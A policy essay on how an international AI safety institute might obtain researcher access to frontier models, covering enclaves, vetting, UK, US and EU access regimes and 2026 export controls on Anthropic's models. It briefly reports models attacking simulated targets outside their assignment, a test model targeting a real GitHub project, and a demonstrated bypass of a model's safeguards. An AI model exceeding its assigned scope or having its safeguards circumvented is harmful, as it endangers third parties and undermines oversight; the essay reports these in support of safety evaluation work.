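Structured access protects best against theft, because the model never leaves the developer's computers. It allows all the black-box research described earlier and can also allow fine-tuning. Customers have been able to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o, once a frontier model, through Microsoft's cloud service without receiving the weights. Safety researchers would need a version of the service that doesn't filter the training examples.

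Researchers can also do interpretability work through such a channel if the developer builds the necessary tools. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire may provide the first good evidence of how well this works. Some risk would remain because activations and gradients can help a determined researcher infer the weights, so the developer would have to limit and record what researchers did.

Secure rooms on the developer's premises are better suited to documents. Researchers could read internal test reports, examine training data and check the company's safety claims without taking copies home. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and staff screening for outside inspections. METR's work inside OpenAI and Anthropic shows that frontier developers can host outsiders, although its arrangements at Anthropic are more like an employee's than those of a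 visitor to a secure room. Secure rooms work less well for large experiments that need the institute's own software and dozens of people. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will require simpler bureaucratic procedures and technical systems that can expand.

Another method hides the model from the researcher and the tests from the developer. It uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted even from the computer's owner. The developer sends in the model, the researcher sends in the test questions, and only the results they have agreed on come out. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testers need this protection as much as developers do, and that existing methods protect testers especially poorly. If a developer sees the questions, it can train its next model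 on them, which makes a high score much less meaningful.

The non-profit OpenMined tried the idea in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how they ran a set of biology questions on an Nvidia H100 chip, using an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. The model was GPT-2, released in 2019, and the questions were public, so neither side had secrets at stake, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges.

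In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with a private model and confidential tests, which it called the first of its kind. Its partners included OpenMined and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The trial used a version of Gemini Flash Lite, a light and inexpensive line of models. Google DeepMind calls the model "frontier class", but the trial does not show that the method is practical for the company's largest models. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and evaluators.

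Enclaves are best for fixed tests that a computer can mark, such as a secret set of biology questions. They suit exploratory research poorly, because a researcher looking for a hidden behavior has to read each answer before deciding what to ask next. Showing researchers the answers would bring back the risk of imitation. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools in general need to handle large computations more efficiently.

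Vetting restricts who gets access without restricting the research itself. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, already vets cybersecurity researchers before giving them more permissive versions of its models, but it does not cover other kinds of safety research. The Mythos incident also shows the limits of vetting, because the group used the access of someone who had been through whatever checks Anthropic and its contractor required. At an international institute, members would first have to agree on who does the vetting, and few governments would want another country's security service to decide which of their scientists could work there.

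Review before publication also permits any kind of research, and evaluators of frontier models already accept it, but the developer could use it to suppress bad news. Cybersecurity researchers have a better arrangement. They report a flaw privately and publish it after the company has had time to fix it. Hurel and colleagues want something similar for AI, with a duty to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours. The institute could add a publication deadline and let an outside arbiter settle disputes over cuts the developer requests. This would let the developer delay findings that could help attackers without letting it suppress findings that are merely embarrassing.

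No single safeguard addresses all of developers' worries. Structured access prevents the simplest kind of theft but does nothing about bad publicity, and vetting may keep out spies but does not save engineers time. Which safeguards an institute needs depends on the project. A secret biology test might need only an enclave, whereas an interpretability study would need structured access, vetted staff and a publication agreement.

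### What the institute could offer

Safeguards only reduce the drawbacks of granting access, and a developer under no obligation still needs a reason to grant it. The institute's expertise could be one. Outsiders notice faults that a company's own staff have missed, and Charnock and colleagues point out that better tests can also show that a model is less dangerous than it seemed, which could spare a developer an unnecessary delay. But METR, AISI and others already offer expertise, and a new institute would take years to match them.

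Credibility with many governments would be harder for a competitor to copy. If 20 member countries agreed to accept the institute's examination in place of their own, a developer could negotiate one contract and host one team, which would save much of the staff time that makes outside testing a burden. This is probably the best offer the institute could make, but it would need those governments to agree. Britain, for example, might be reluctant to rely on a new institute's tests after building up AISI.

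The institute could also maintain a shared standard for access. RUSI argues that without one, each developer has to negotiate alone with governments that want access to its models or control over them. A shared standard would not remove this pressure, but it would help companies resist unusual demands. Developers might value this more than another set of test results, especially if the institute's members promised to follow the standard.

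Credible examination results would most benefit a developer whose models were safer than its competitors'. If most developers agreed to examinations and published the results, customers might suspect the rest of hiding problems. That suspicion could eventually pressure reluctant companies more than the institute's arguments would, but only if customers paid attention and at least one major developer agreed to be examined first.

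The institute would still have less bargaining power than the developers, because a company can release its model without the institute's approval, but the institute would lose much of its purpose without access to models. It would be tempted to offer secrecy in return for access, but it would then lose the credibility that makes its approval valuable. It should therefore settle its right to publish unfavorable results before its researchers depend on a developer's models, while it can still refuse a deal.

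## What voluntary agreements and legal powers have obtained

Britain and the United States have sought access to developers' models through voluntary agreements since 2023, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its demands for access by law since 2 August 2026. Their results are the best guide to what a central institute could expect, though the institute would probably get less access, because developers have more reason to please a national government than an international laboratory.

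### From promises to agreements

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. At the AI Safety Summit that November, developers and governments agreed to cooperate on testing, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to carry it out. Japan set up another in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe all three as technical government bodies concerned with the safety of advanced AI, without regulatory powers. The institutes could not compel a company to grant their requests for access to its models.

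The American institute announced written agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to suit its own priorities. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American developer now takes part, although its list of five omits Meta.

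According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Officials from other agencies can join the evaluations. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use secret information, such as knowledge about weapons, that they could not use in an ordinary test.

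This covers the most important parts of AL1, the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues describe. NIST's announcement does not mention fine-tuning, training data, weights or a minimum testing period. It is therefore evidence that developers will remove safeguards for a government they trust, but not that they will give that government access to a model's internals.

The announcement also does not specify who may publish the results. ABC News reports that in August 2026 Congress began to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing its own results. By October the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Some critics fear that the administration could alter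 or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

In August the administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework by September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders cannot compare its terms with what other governments get. The terms may not last, because as of May CAISI had no permanent legal standing and Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would have provided it (Tom's Hardware).

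CAISI has obtained much of the access that outside testers want, but the scientific community has received little from it. If a central institute negotiated only over access, its members could likewise learn more about the models while universities and other laboratories remained unable to check or build on the work.

### How Britain lost access and got it back

AISI has used its access more openly, at least in some cases. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off for the tests, and AISI reported afterwards that the model had sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. This case suggests that a public body with no legal powers can get a model early, have some safeguards turned off, and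 still publish findings unwelcome to the company.

Such arrangements are fragile. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 in July but did not give it Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September, although similar American bodies received it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* calls this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

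Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head is one of the two officials CAISI's transferred staff are to report to.

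The US government said it wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early access to Astra is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless American testers had finished with the model first. De Zoete cited Astra as evidence that AISI's "trusted relationships" still gave it access to the models that mattered most.

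On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, so developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two new OpenAI models had already launched on 22 September. AISI could still study them, but it was too late to find a fault that could have delayed or changed their release.

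This is discouraging for a central institute, because AISI is about as well placed as a foreign public body can be. It has more money than any similar government body, long experience with the developers, and the backing of a government closely allied with the United States. In late October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for researchers and computers, but AISI's difficulty in September was that it had no right to access the models.

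The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew much the same conclusion in *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026. The committee credits voluntary cooperation with making AISI's work possible, but warns that such cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release or oblige a company to act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. It lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards.

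The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wants a body separate from AISI with powers to require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and block deployment. AISI would supply technical evidence but would not become a regulator. This division makes sense because developers are wary of regulators.

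Even with such a law, Britain would have limited leverage. Most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, which the committee describes as beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer using a model only in its own offices in San Francisco could ignore the condition until it wanted to sell to British customers.

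### What the EU can demand

The EU has a larger market and stronger powers. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer of general-purpose models to supply documents and other information. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states.

The Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on only two grounds. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* sets them out in full. The Office may check whether a developer is obeying the Act when the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough. It may also investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. Such an investigation might follow a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office.

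When the Commission requests access to a model, it must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, the deadline, and the possible fines, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also order measures to reduce risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither AISI nor CAISI can impose comparable sanctions.

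Article 92 itself mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer's lawyers could have argued for years about what that includes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, removes most of the doubt. Access may include:

- the model through an API;
- its source code and weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts it;
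- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

On paper, the access the Commission can demand goes beyond AL3, the deepest level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, and beyond what METR's embedded team has at Anthropic. But the access must suit the evaluation's purpose, so the Commission could not demand a model's weights just to find out whether it answers questions about explosives.

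Several details address problems that testers have met. The Commission can specify the speed and volume at which the model must respond, which would prevent a developer from technically complying while imposing the low usage caps that testers complained about in July. The developer also may not add technical or other constraints that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This would keep test questions secret, as a secure enclave does, but only if the developer's engineers turned off every log.

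The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, either directly from the scientific panel or through a standing list of people who answered a public call or ordinary public procurement. Under the regulation, it is to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. Because this test mentions owners, organisations can presumably be appointed too, and a central institute might apply.

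It might not pass, however, because the Commission must also consider any contracts that an expert has had with the developer under evaluation, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. An institute that had negotiated access agreements with five companies would have five such contracts. Shared staff, such as dual appointees, would also count against it. The regulation requires the Commission to weigh these ties but does not make them disqualifying, so a contract that involved no payment might do little harm. Developers may submit objections to an expert's independence, though, and would be sure to cite such a contract.

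An appointment would also be less useful for research than the list of technical means suggests. The Commission obtains access for one evaluation with a stated purpose, and the experts must protect the developer's confidential information. The rules on experts give them no right to publish. Suppose an interpretability team from the institute examined a model's weights for signs of deception and noticed something unexpected about how the model stores facts. The team could not simply stay another six months to study it, and might be unable to tell colleagues what it found.

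Timing is another weakness. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a developer that keeps a model for internal use or sells it only elsewhere. If the Commission has initial evidence of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, and these can keep a model off the market. But this emergency power does not give the AI Office the routine early access that CAISI gets from American developers.

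### "Appropriate" access under the code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to a research arrangement than Article 92 is. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories agree to involve outside evaluators in testing their riskiest models. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared in 2025.

The code promises these evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. It could mean an API key for a model with all its safeguards on, or permission to alter the model's activations. A developer could argue that the API key is appropriate because its own staff have already examined the internals. An evaluator looking for concealed abilities would reply that the test is nearly worthless without fine-tuning. The evidence from the auditing games favors the evaluator's argument.

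The July regulation uses the same word, requiring the Commission's access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". But under Article 92 the Commission decides what it needs, and the developer has to provide it or challenge the decision. The developer decides first under the code, and an evaluator who disagrees cannot overrule it. The AI Office could take up the disagreement when it checks whether the developer has kept its commitments, but that would probably be long after the evaluation has ended.

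Signatories to the code also agree to give an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, so that the models can be monitored after release. A central institute could apply for this access without acting for any regulator. But the companies publish their own criteria for choosing among applicants, and they need not offer access to a model that counts as no riskier than one already shown to be safe. This access would be a modest start for an institute that mainly wanted to study released models from outside.

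### Outside audits in the United States

American law requires much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing their models. It does not require them to use outside evaluators, so a company could comply by reporting that it used none. It also gives researchers no right of access to the models.

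In the White House accord of September 2026, the companies committed themselves to "four layers of controls and audits", which include audits by an external firm as well as internal evaluations and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. But MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* notes that the commitments are voluntary, and Trump's description of them as "morally binding" does not make them enforceable.

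The auditors' task is to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). This would catch an agent that broke into another company's computers without being asked. But it might miss a model that worked as intended and was still dangerous, perhaps because its designers had not thought about what a skilled criminal could do with it. Safety researchers spend much of their time on questions like this that designers did not ask.

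An auditor also needs only enough access to judge one company. A researcher may want to compare several companies' models, repeat an experiment for months and publish the method so that others can check it. The reported terms of the accord offer such a researcher nothing unless a developer chooses a research organisation as its auditor. Five days after the companies signed, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate the government's dealings with the industry. On 9 October it told developers to report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Researchers can use incident reports to decide what to study if the government passes them on.

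### What institutes may tell one another

If a central institute could not get models from developers, it might get information from the national bodies that do. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, exists partly to share such information. Participants agreed to share research findings, domestic evaluation results, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools, but only "as appropriate", so each institute can decide what to withhold.

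In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes that before sharing useful information, an institute ask whether the information might contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak might help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the whole network. If either is a clear yes, it withholds the information from the network but may still give it to a trusted ally. It judges all other cases individually.

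| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluations and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident; lessons in running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research results; detailed evaluation methods; risk estimates and forecasts; evaluation results once the model is public |
| Withhold from the network | Evaluation results before release; access to unreleased models; weights, private datasets and other trade secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

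The British and American institutes clearly benefit from sharing information with other institutes. If many countries use similar tests, developers do not have to meet different demands in each, and they have less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Other institutes can also take on part of the work. But companies may stop cooperating if an institute is careless with their secrets. Sharing test methods can be dangerous too, because a technique for drawing out a model's knowledge of weapons would also work for a terrorist.

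Thurnherr's scheme is an argument about what would be in the two institutes' interest, and its ratings are judgments that aren't based on a record of past leaks. Thurnherr also assumes that the institutes depend on developers' goodwill, but acknowledges that if they gained the legal power to compel disclosure, friendly relations would matter less and they could share more. A central institute therefore has another reason to care whether Parliament adopts the Commons committee's proposal.

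The list of what to withhold currently contains almost everything that the institute would find hardest to get elsewhere. The institute could write its own standards and testing software, and AISI already publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, but the institute cannot produce an unreleased model. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered at the end of November 2026 to open up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). AISI can share its staff's experience freely, but it would need the developers' consent, and perhaps Washington's, before it let other countries use its access to models.

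Thurnherr raises one objection to sharing, which is that if every national body adopts the same methods, they may all overlook the same fault, so some duplication is healthy. This objection applies more strongly to a central institute. Ho and colleagues expected research to benefit from concentration in a single community, but competent teams disagree about which tools detect deception, and a single community might settle on the wrong one too soon.

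### Inherited rights and new ones

The table compares the terms on which public bodies get access. It includes outside experts acting for the Commission because that role is the most open to an international institute.

| Body | Basis for access | Access before release | Depth of access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Voluntary arrangements | Often, but not to Mythos 5.1 | Some safeguards off in the Astra tests | Publishes some results |
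| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Yes | Safeguards often reduced or removed; classified testing | Stopped publishing in 2026 |
| European Commission | Law, backed by fines | No routine right | Up to employee level, including weights, if the purpose requires it | Must protect business secrets |
| Experts appointed by the Commission | Appointment by the Commission | Same as the Commission | Whatever the Commission obtains for them | No right of their own |

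A central institute could not take over CAISI's agreements. Developers signed them with a part of their own government that serves as the industry's main contact in Washington. Some of the testing is also classified, so the institute's researchers, who would come from dozens of countries, could not expect to observe it.

Britain could offer AISI, which already works with foreign partners, as the core of a new institute. The institute would then begin with tested software and experienced staff whom the developers know. But the developers agreed to work with a British agency, and they would want to reconsider if AISI's new colleagues included citizens of countries they distrust. So would the American government, which objected for a time even to Britain.

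The institute could benefit from the Commission's powers only by being appointed to individual evaluations. Individual researchers might have a better chance of appointment than the institute, because the Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. They would gain experience with models that few outsiders have examined so closely. But they would have to keep what they learned about a particular model within the Commission, and their work for a regulator could make developers warier of the institute.

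The institute would therefore have to negotiate its own access, but it could copy terms that developers have already accepted or been forced to accept. CAISI's agreements are a precedent for early access with safeguards removed, and AISI's report on Astra is a precedent for publishing unwelcome results. The EU regulation is the most useful model for the technical terms, especially its minimum response speeds and limits on logging. No public body has yet obtained all of these terms by consent, and the strongest come from a regulator that can impose fines. A new institute could reasonably start by asking for early access, reduced safeguards and the right to publish its results, and ask for weights and training data later.

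## How home governments decide who gets access

Even if a central institute and a developer agree on every term, the developer's home government may forbid the company to share its models. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold its two newest models from all foreigners. It lifted the order after eighteen days, but the EU waited until September for a model that selected partners had received in June.

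### Anthropic's models from April to September 2026

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April and limited access to vetted organisations. AISI was among the first testers outside the United States, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. No EU body had the model, although OpenAI let the EU use its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May. Mint reported in early June that when the European Commission pressed for Mythos, Anthropic told it that sharing the model would need the US government's permission.

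This permission was probably a political understanding rather than a legal requirement, because no American export control on a particular frontier model was known to exist when Anthropic spoke to the Commission. The first known control of this kind was the later order of 12 June, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

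On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before anyone else. Officials could have a model for up to 30 days before its release and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next (S&P Global, 2026). Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, were to measure models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which the arrangement applies (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). The measurements are classified, so outsiders cannot tell which models qualify. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing of AI models (K&L Gates, 2026).

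Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed an export licence requirement on Anthropic anyway. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group. The department's letter barred access to both by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

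On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). These partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department dropped the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including for foreigners inside the United States (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). In return, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security problems proactively, among other things (DW).

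| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Switched off for all customers | Switched off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Trusted American partners, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | General public | Approved American organisations |
| July | General public | AISI is testing it |
| 10 September | General public | The EU's cybersecurity agency is testing it |

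From 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to share Mythos 5 with Europeans. But it restored the model first to approved American organisations and worked with the US government on wider access, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The government therefore seems to have still influenced access after its order ended. Anthropic and the EU were also arguing about the type and scope of access, which contributed to the delay.

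### When the EU's agency got Mythos

Reports disagree on when ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, first had access. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report of 25 June, says Anthropic initially gave ENISA access at the start of June. But on 2 June a Commission spokesman was still welcoming news of "potential future access". Bloomberg reported on 10 September that Anthropic had proposed access in late May and that months of wrangling followed. The Commission confirmed the same day that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it.

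The June report probably described an offer as if it were working access. ENISA might have had the original Mythos for a few days before the ban, but Bloomberg's September account does not mention this. The safest conclusion is that ENISA had an offer by early June and Mythos 5 by 10 September.

Press reports differ on how long the EU waited for access to Mythos 5, apparently because they count from different dates. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations, presumably counted from the April preview. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) gives three months, counted from June, when selected partners received Mythos 5.

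ENISA already had OpenAI's newest models by then, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are under the same government, so the difference in access suggests that a developer's own choices still matter. The access Anthropic granted was also partly out of date, because it did not include Mythos 5.1, which the company had launched nine days before the Commission's announcement.

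### How using a model became an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates what American companies may send abroad. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

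An export in this sense need not cross a border. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in its office, American law counts this as an export to Brazil, known as a "deemed export". The rule covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green card holder), as well as organisations not incorporated in the United States.

The deemed-export rule applies only if the company actually "releases" technology, and it is doubtful whether answering a prompt does that. The main objection in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is that a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. The US Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer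 can sometimes work out the source code from it.

Mayer Brown lists three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that exclude remote use of software from export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

Commerce could reply that the risk of distillation makes a model different from ordinary software. Rozenshtein suggests it could also rely on export law's definition of technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might meet that definition. But this argument would justify blocking only the dangerous answers. To ban all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

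The regulation the department cited is another weakness. It covers military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but the department applied the requirement to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the requirement a week later, but this did not settle whether it had the authority to impose it.

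Deeper access would give the government a much stronger legal case for controlling it. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and letting a foreign researcher inspect them is probably a release. Activations, gradients and internal documents on training fall between the weights and a model's ordinary answers, but all of them reveal more of the technology than those answers do. An institute's interpretability researchers would therefore need the access that the US government could most easily control.

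The Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have introduced a general licence requirement for model weights, so none is in force. This gives an institute little security, because the government could still impose a licence requirement overnight with a letter to a single developer.

### An institute with staff from many countries

Putting the institute in the United States would not give its foreign researchers access, because the June order applied to foreigners inside the country. Sending them to work at a developer would not help, because the order covered even foreign employees in Anthropic's own offices. Structured access would not help either, because Commerce treated remote queries as exports. The institute itself would count as foreign unless its founders incorporated it under American law.

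Suppose an institute has 200 researchers, 30% of them American citizens or permanent residents. Under a similar order, 60 could continue to use the model and 140 would have to stop. If the institute had formed its teams of five without regard to nationality, the chance that a given team would keep full access would be 0.3^5, or about one in 400. Almost every team would have at least one member who lost access, and those who kept it could not freely show their colleagues the technology they were studying.

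The institute would also have to check its software. Greenberg Traurig warns that foreign staff can reach a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools or AI agents that send it requests. For example, a Canadian researcher who never opens Mythos 5 could still use it through an agent that a colleague had set up.

Contracts with several developers would give little protection against a ban by a government they share. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of refusing access in a given year, the chance that all five refuse is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. But if their government has a 20% chance of forbidding access to all of them, the chance of losing all five is at least 20%. The June order applied only to Anthropic, but Mayer Brown reports that another developer limited a launch to a small group of partners that month at the government's request.

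Commerce's exemption of 26 June covered whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so nobody had to divide a team by nationality. An institute could ask for the same terms before it opened, with a licence that covered new recruits automatically and a notice period before any suspension. It would have a harder case to make than the first beneficiaries, which were American organisations protecting American infrastructure. The government could still revoke the licence in an emergency.

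Export controls could even help the institute recruit. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would shut out developers' own foreign researchers, perhaps including some of those needed to fix the fault that worried the government. Safety researchers who can no longer open the model have less reason to stay, and the developer loses less if they leave, so recruiting them would do little of the harm described earlier. But the institute could not restore their access without an exemption of its own.

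### The government's case and its critics

David Sacks, a former White House official in charge of AI policy, has given the fullest account of the government's reasons, and Rozenshtein summarises it. Sacks said that a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make the model work as a cyber weapon. By his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export law only when Anthropic refused. Kessler says the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

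The argument for acting quickly holds whether or not Sacks was right about the flaw. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) acknowledges that nobody can take a dangerous ability back from people who have already used it. If officials wait to find out how bad a flaw is, and it turns out to be serious, attackers will have had the model in the meantime, whereas customers lose a few weeks' use if a suspension turns out to be mistaken. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes stopping access first and judging the technical facts later as the cautious course.

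The government also had reason to worry about foreign users. RUSI recounts a case, reported by Anthropic, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had also gained access to Mythos, but the report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

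Anthropic disputes the facts, saying the demonstration found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. When Anthropic made its statement, the government had given it only verbal evidence. If Anthropic is right, the order kept very little from attackers, because they could have used another model.

Even if the flaw was serious, caution was a better reason for a short suspension for everyone than for a ban on foreigners, because an American criminal could use the same flaw to get around the safeguards. Commerce probably restricted access by nationality because it was using export law, but that made the order a poor fit for the danger the government described.

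Hoefer identifies a wider disagreement behind the dispute, over whether a government should restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something new, or restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. The broader test is easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do. But it would be worse for a central institute, because almost every frontier model has some dangerous ability, so the institute's access would always be in question. Under the narrower test, a model would become available once others had caught up.

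The European Commission objected within two days that export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). Unequal treatment alone is not a strong complaint, because governments routinely keep military secrets from foreigners, but the objection is much stronger when it concerns defending computer systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said Europe needs these models because they can find weaknesses in the supply chains of computer systems. European and American hospitals often run the same software. If only Americans can use these models to search it for flaws, attackers may find the remaining flaws first in Europe and use them in both places.

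RUSI's main criticism is that the US government decides who gets access using a classified threshold and an undisclosed list of trusted partners, so an excluded organisation cannot find out why it failed or what it would have to change. RUSI accepts that states may need to see powerful models early and keep some details secret. The EU's AI Office also demands access to models, but under a published law. RUSI adds that "trusted partner" is a political label that doesn't specify what a partner may do with a model or for how long.

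RUSI also worries that developers will adapt to the government's wishes because early access and trusted status can bring them contracts. It would prefer published criteria based on familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. It asks, for example, whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was just the period the parties could agree on. RUSI concedes that agreeing on standards takes time, so it would begin with a few basic rules on disclosure.

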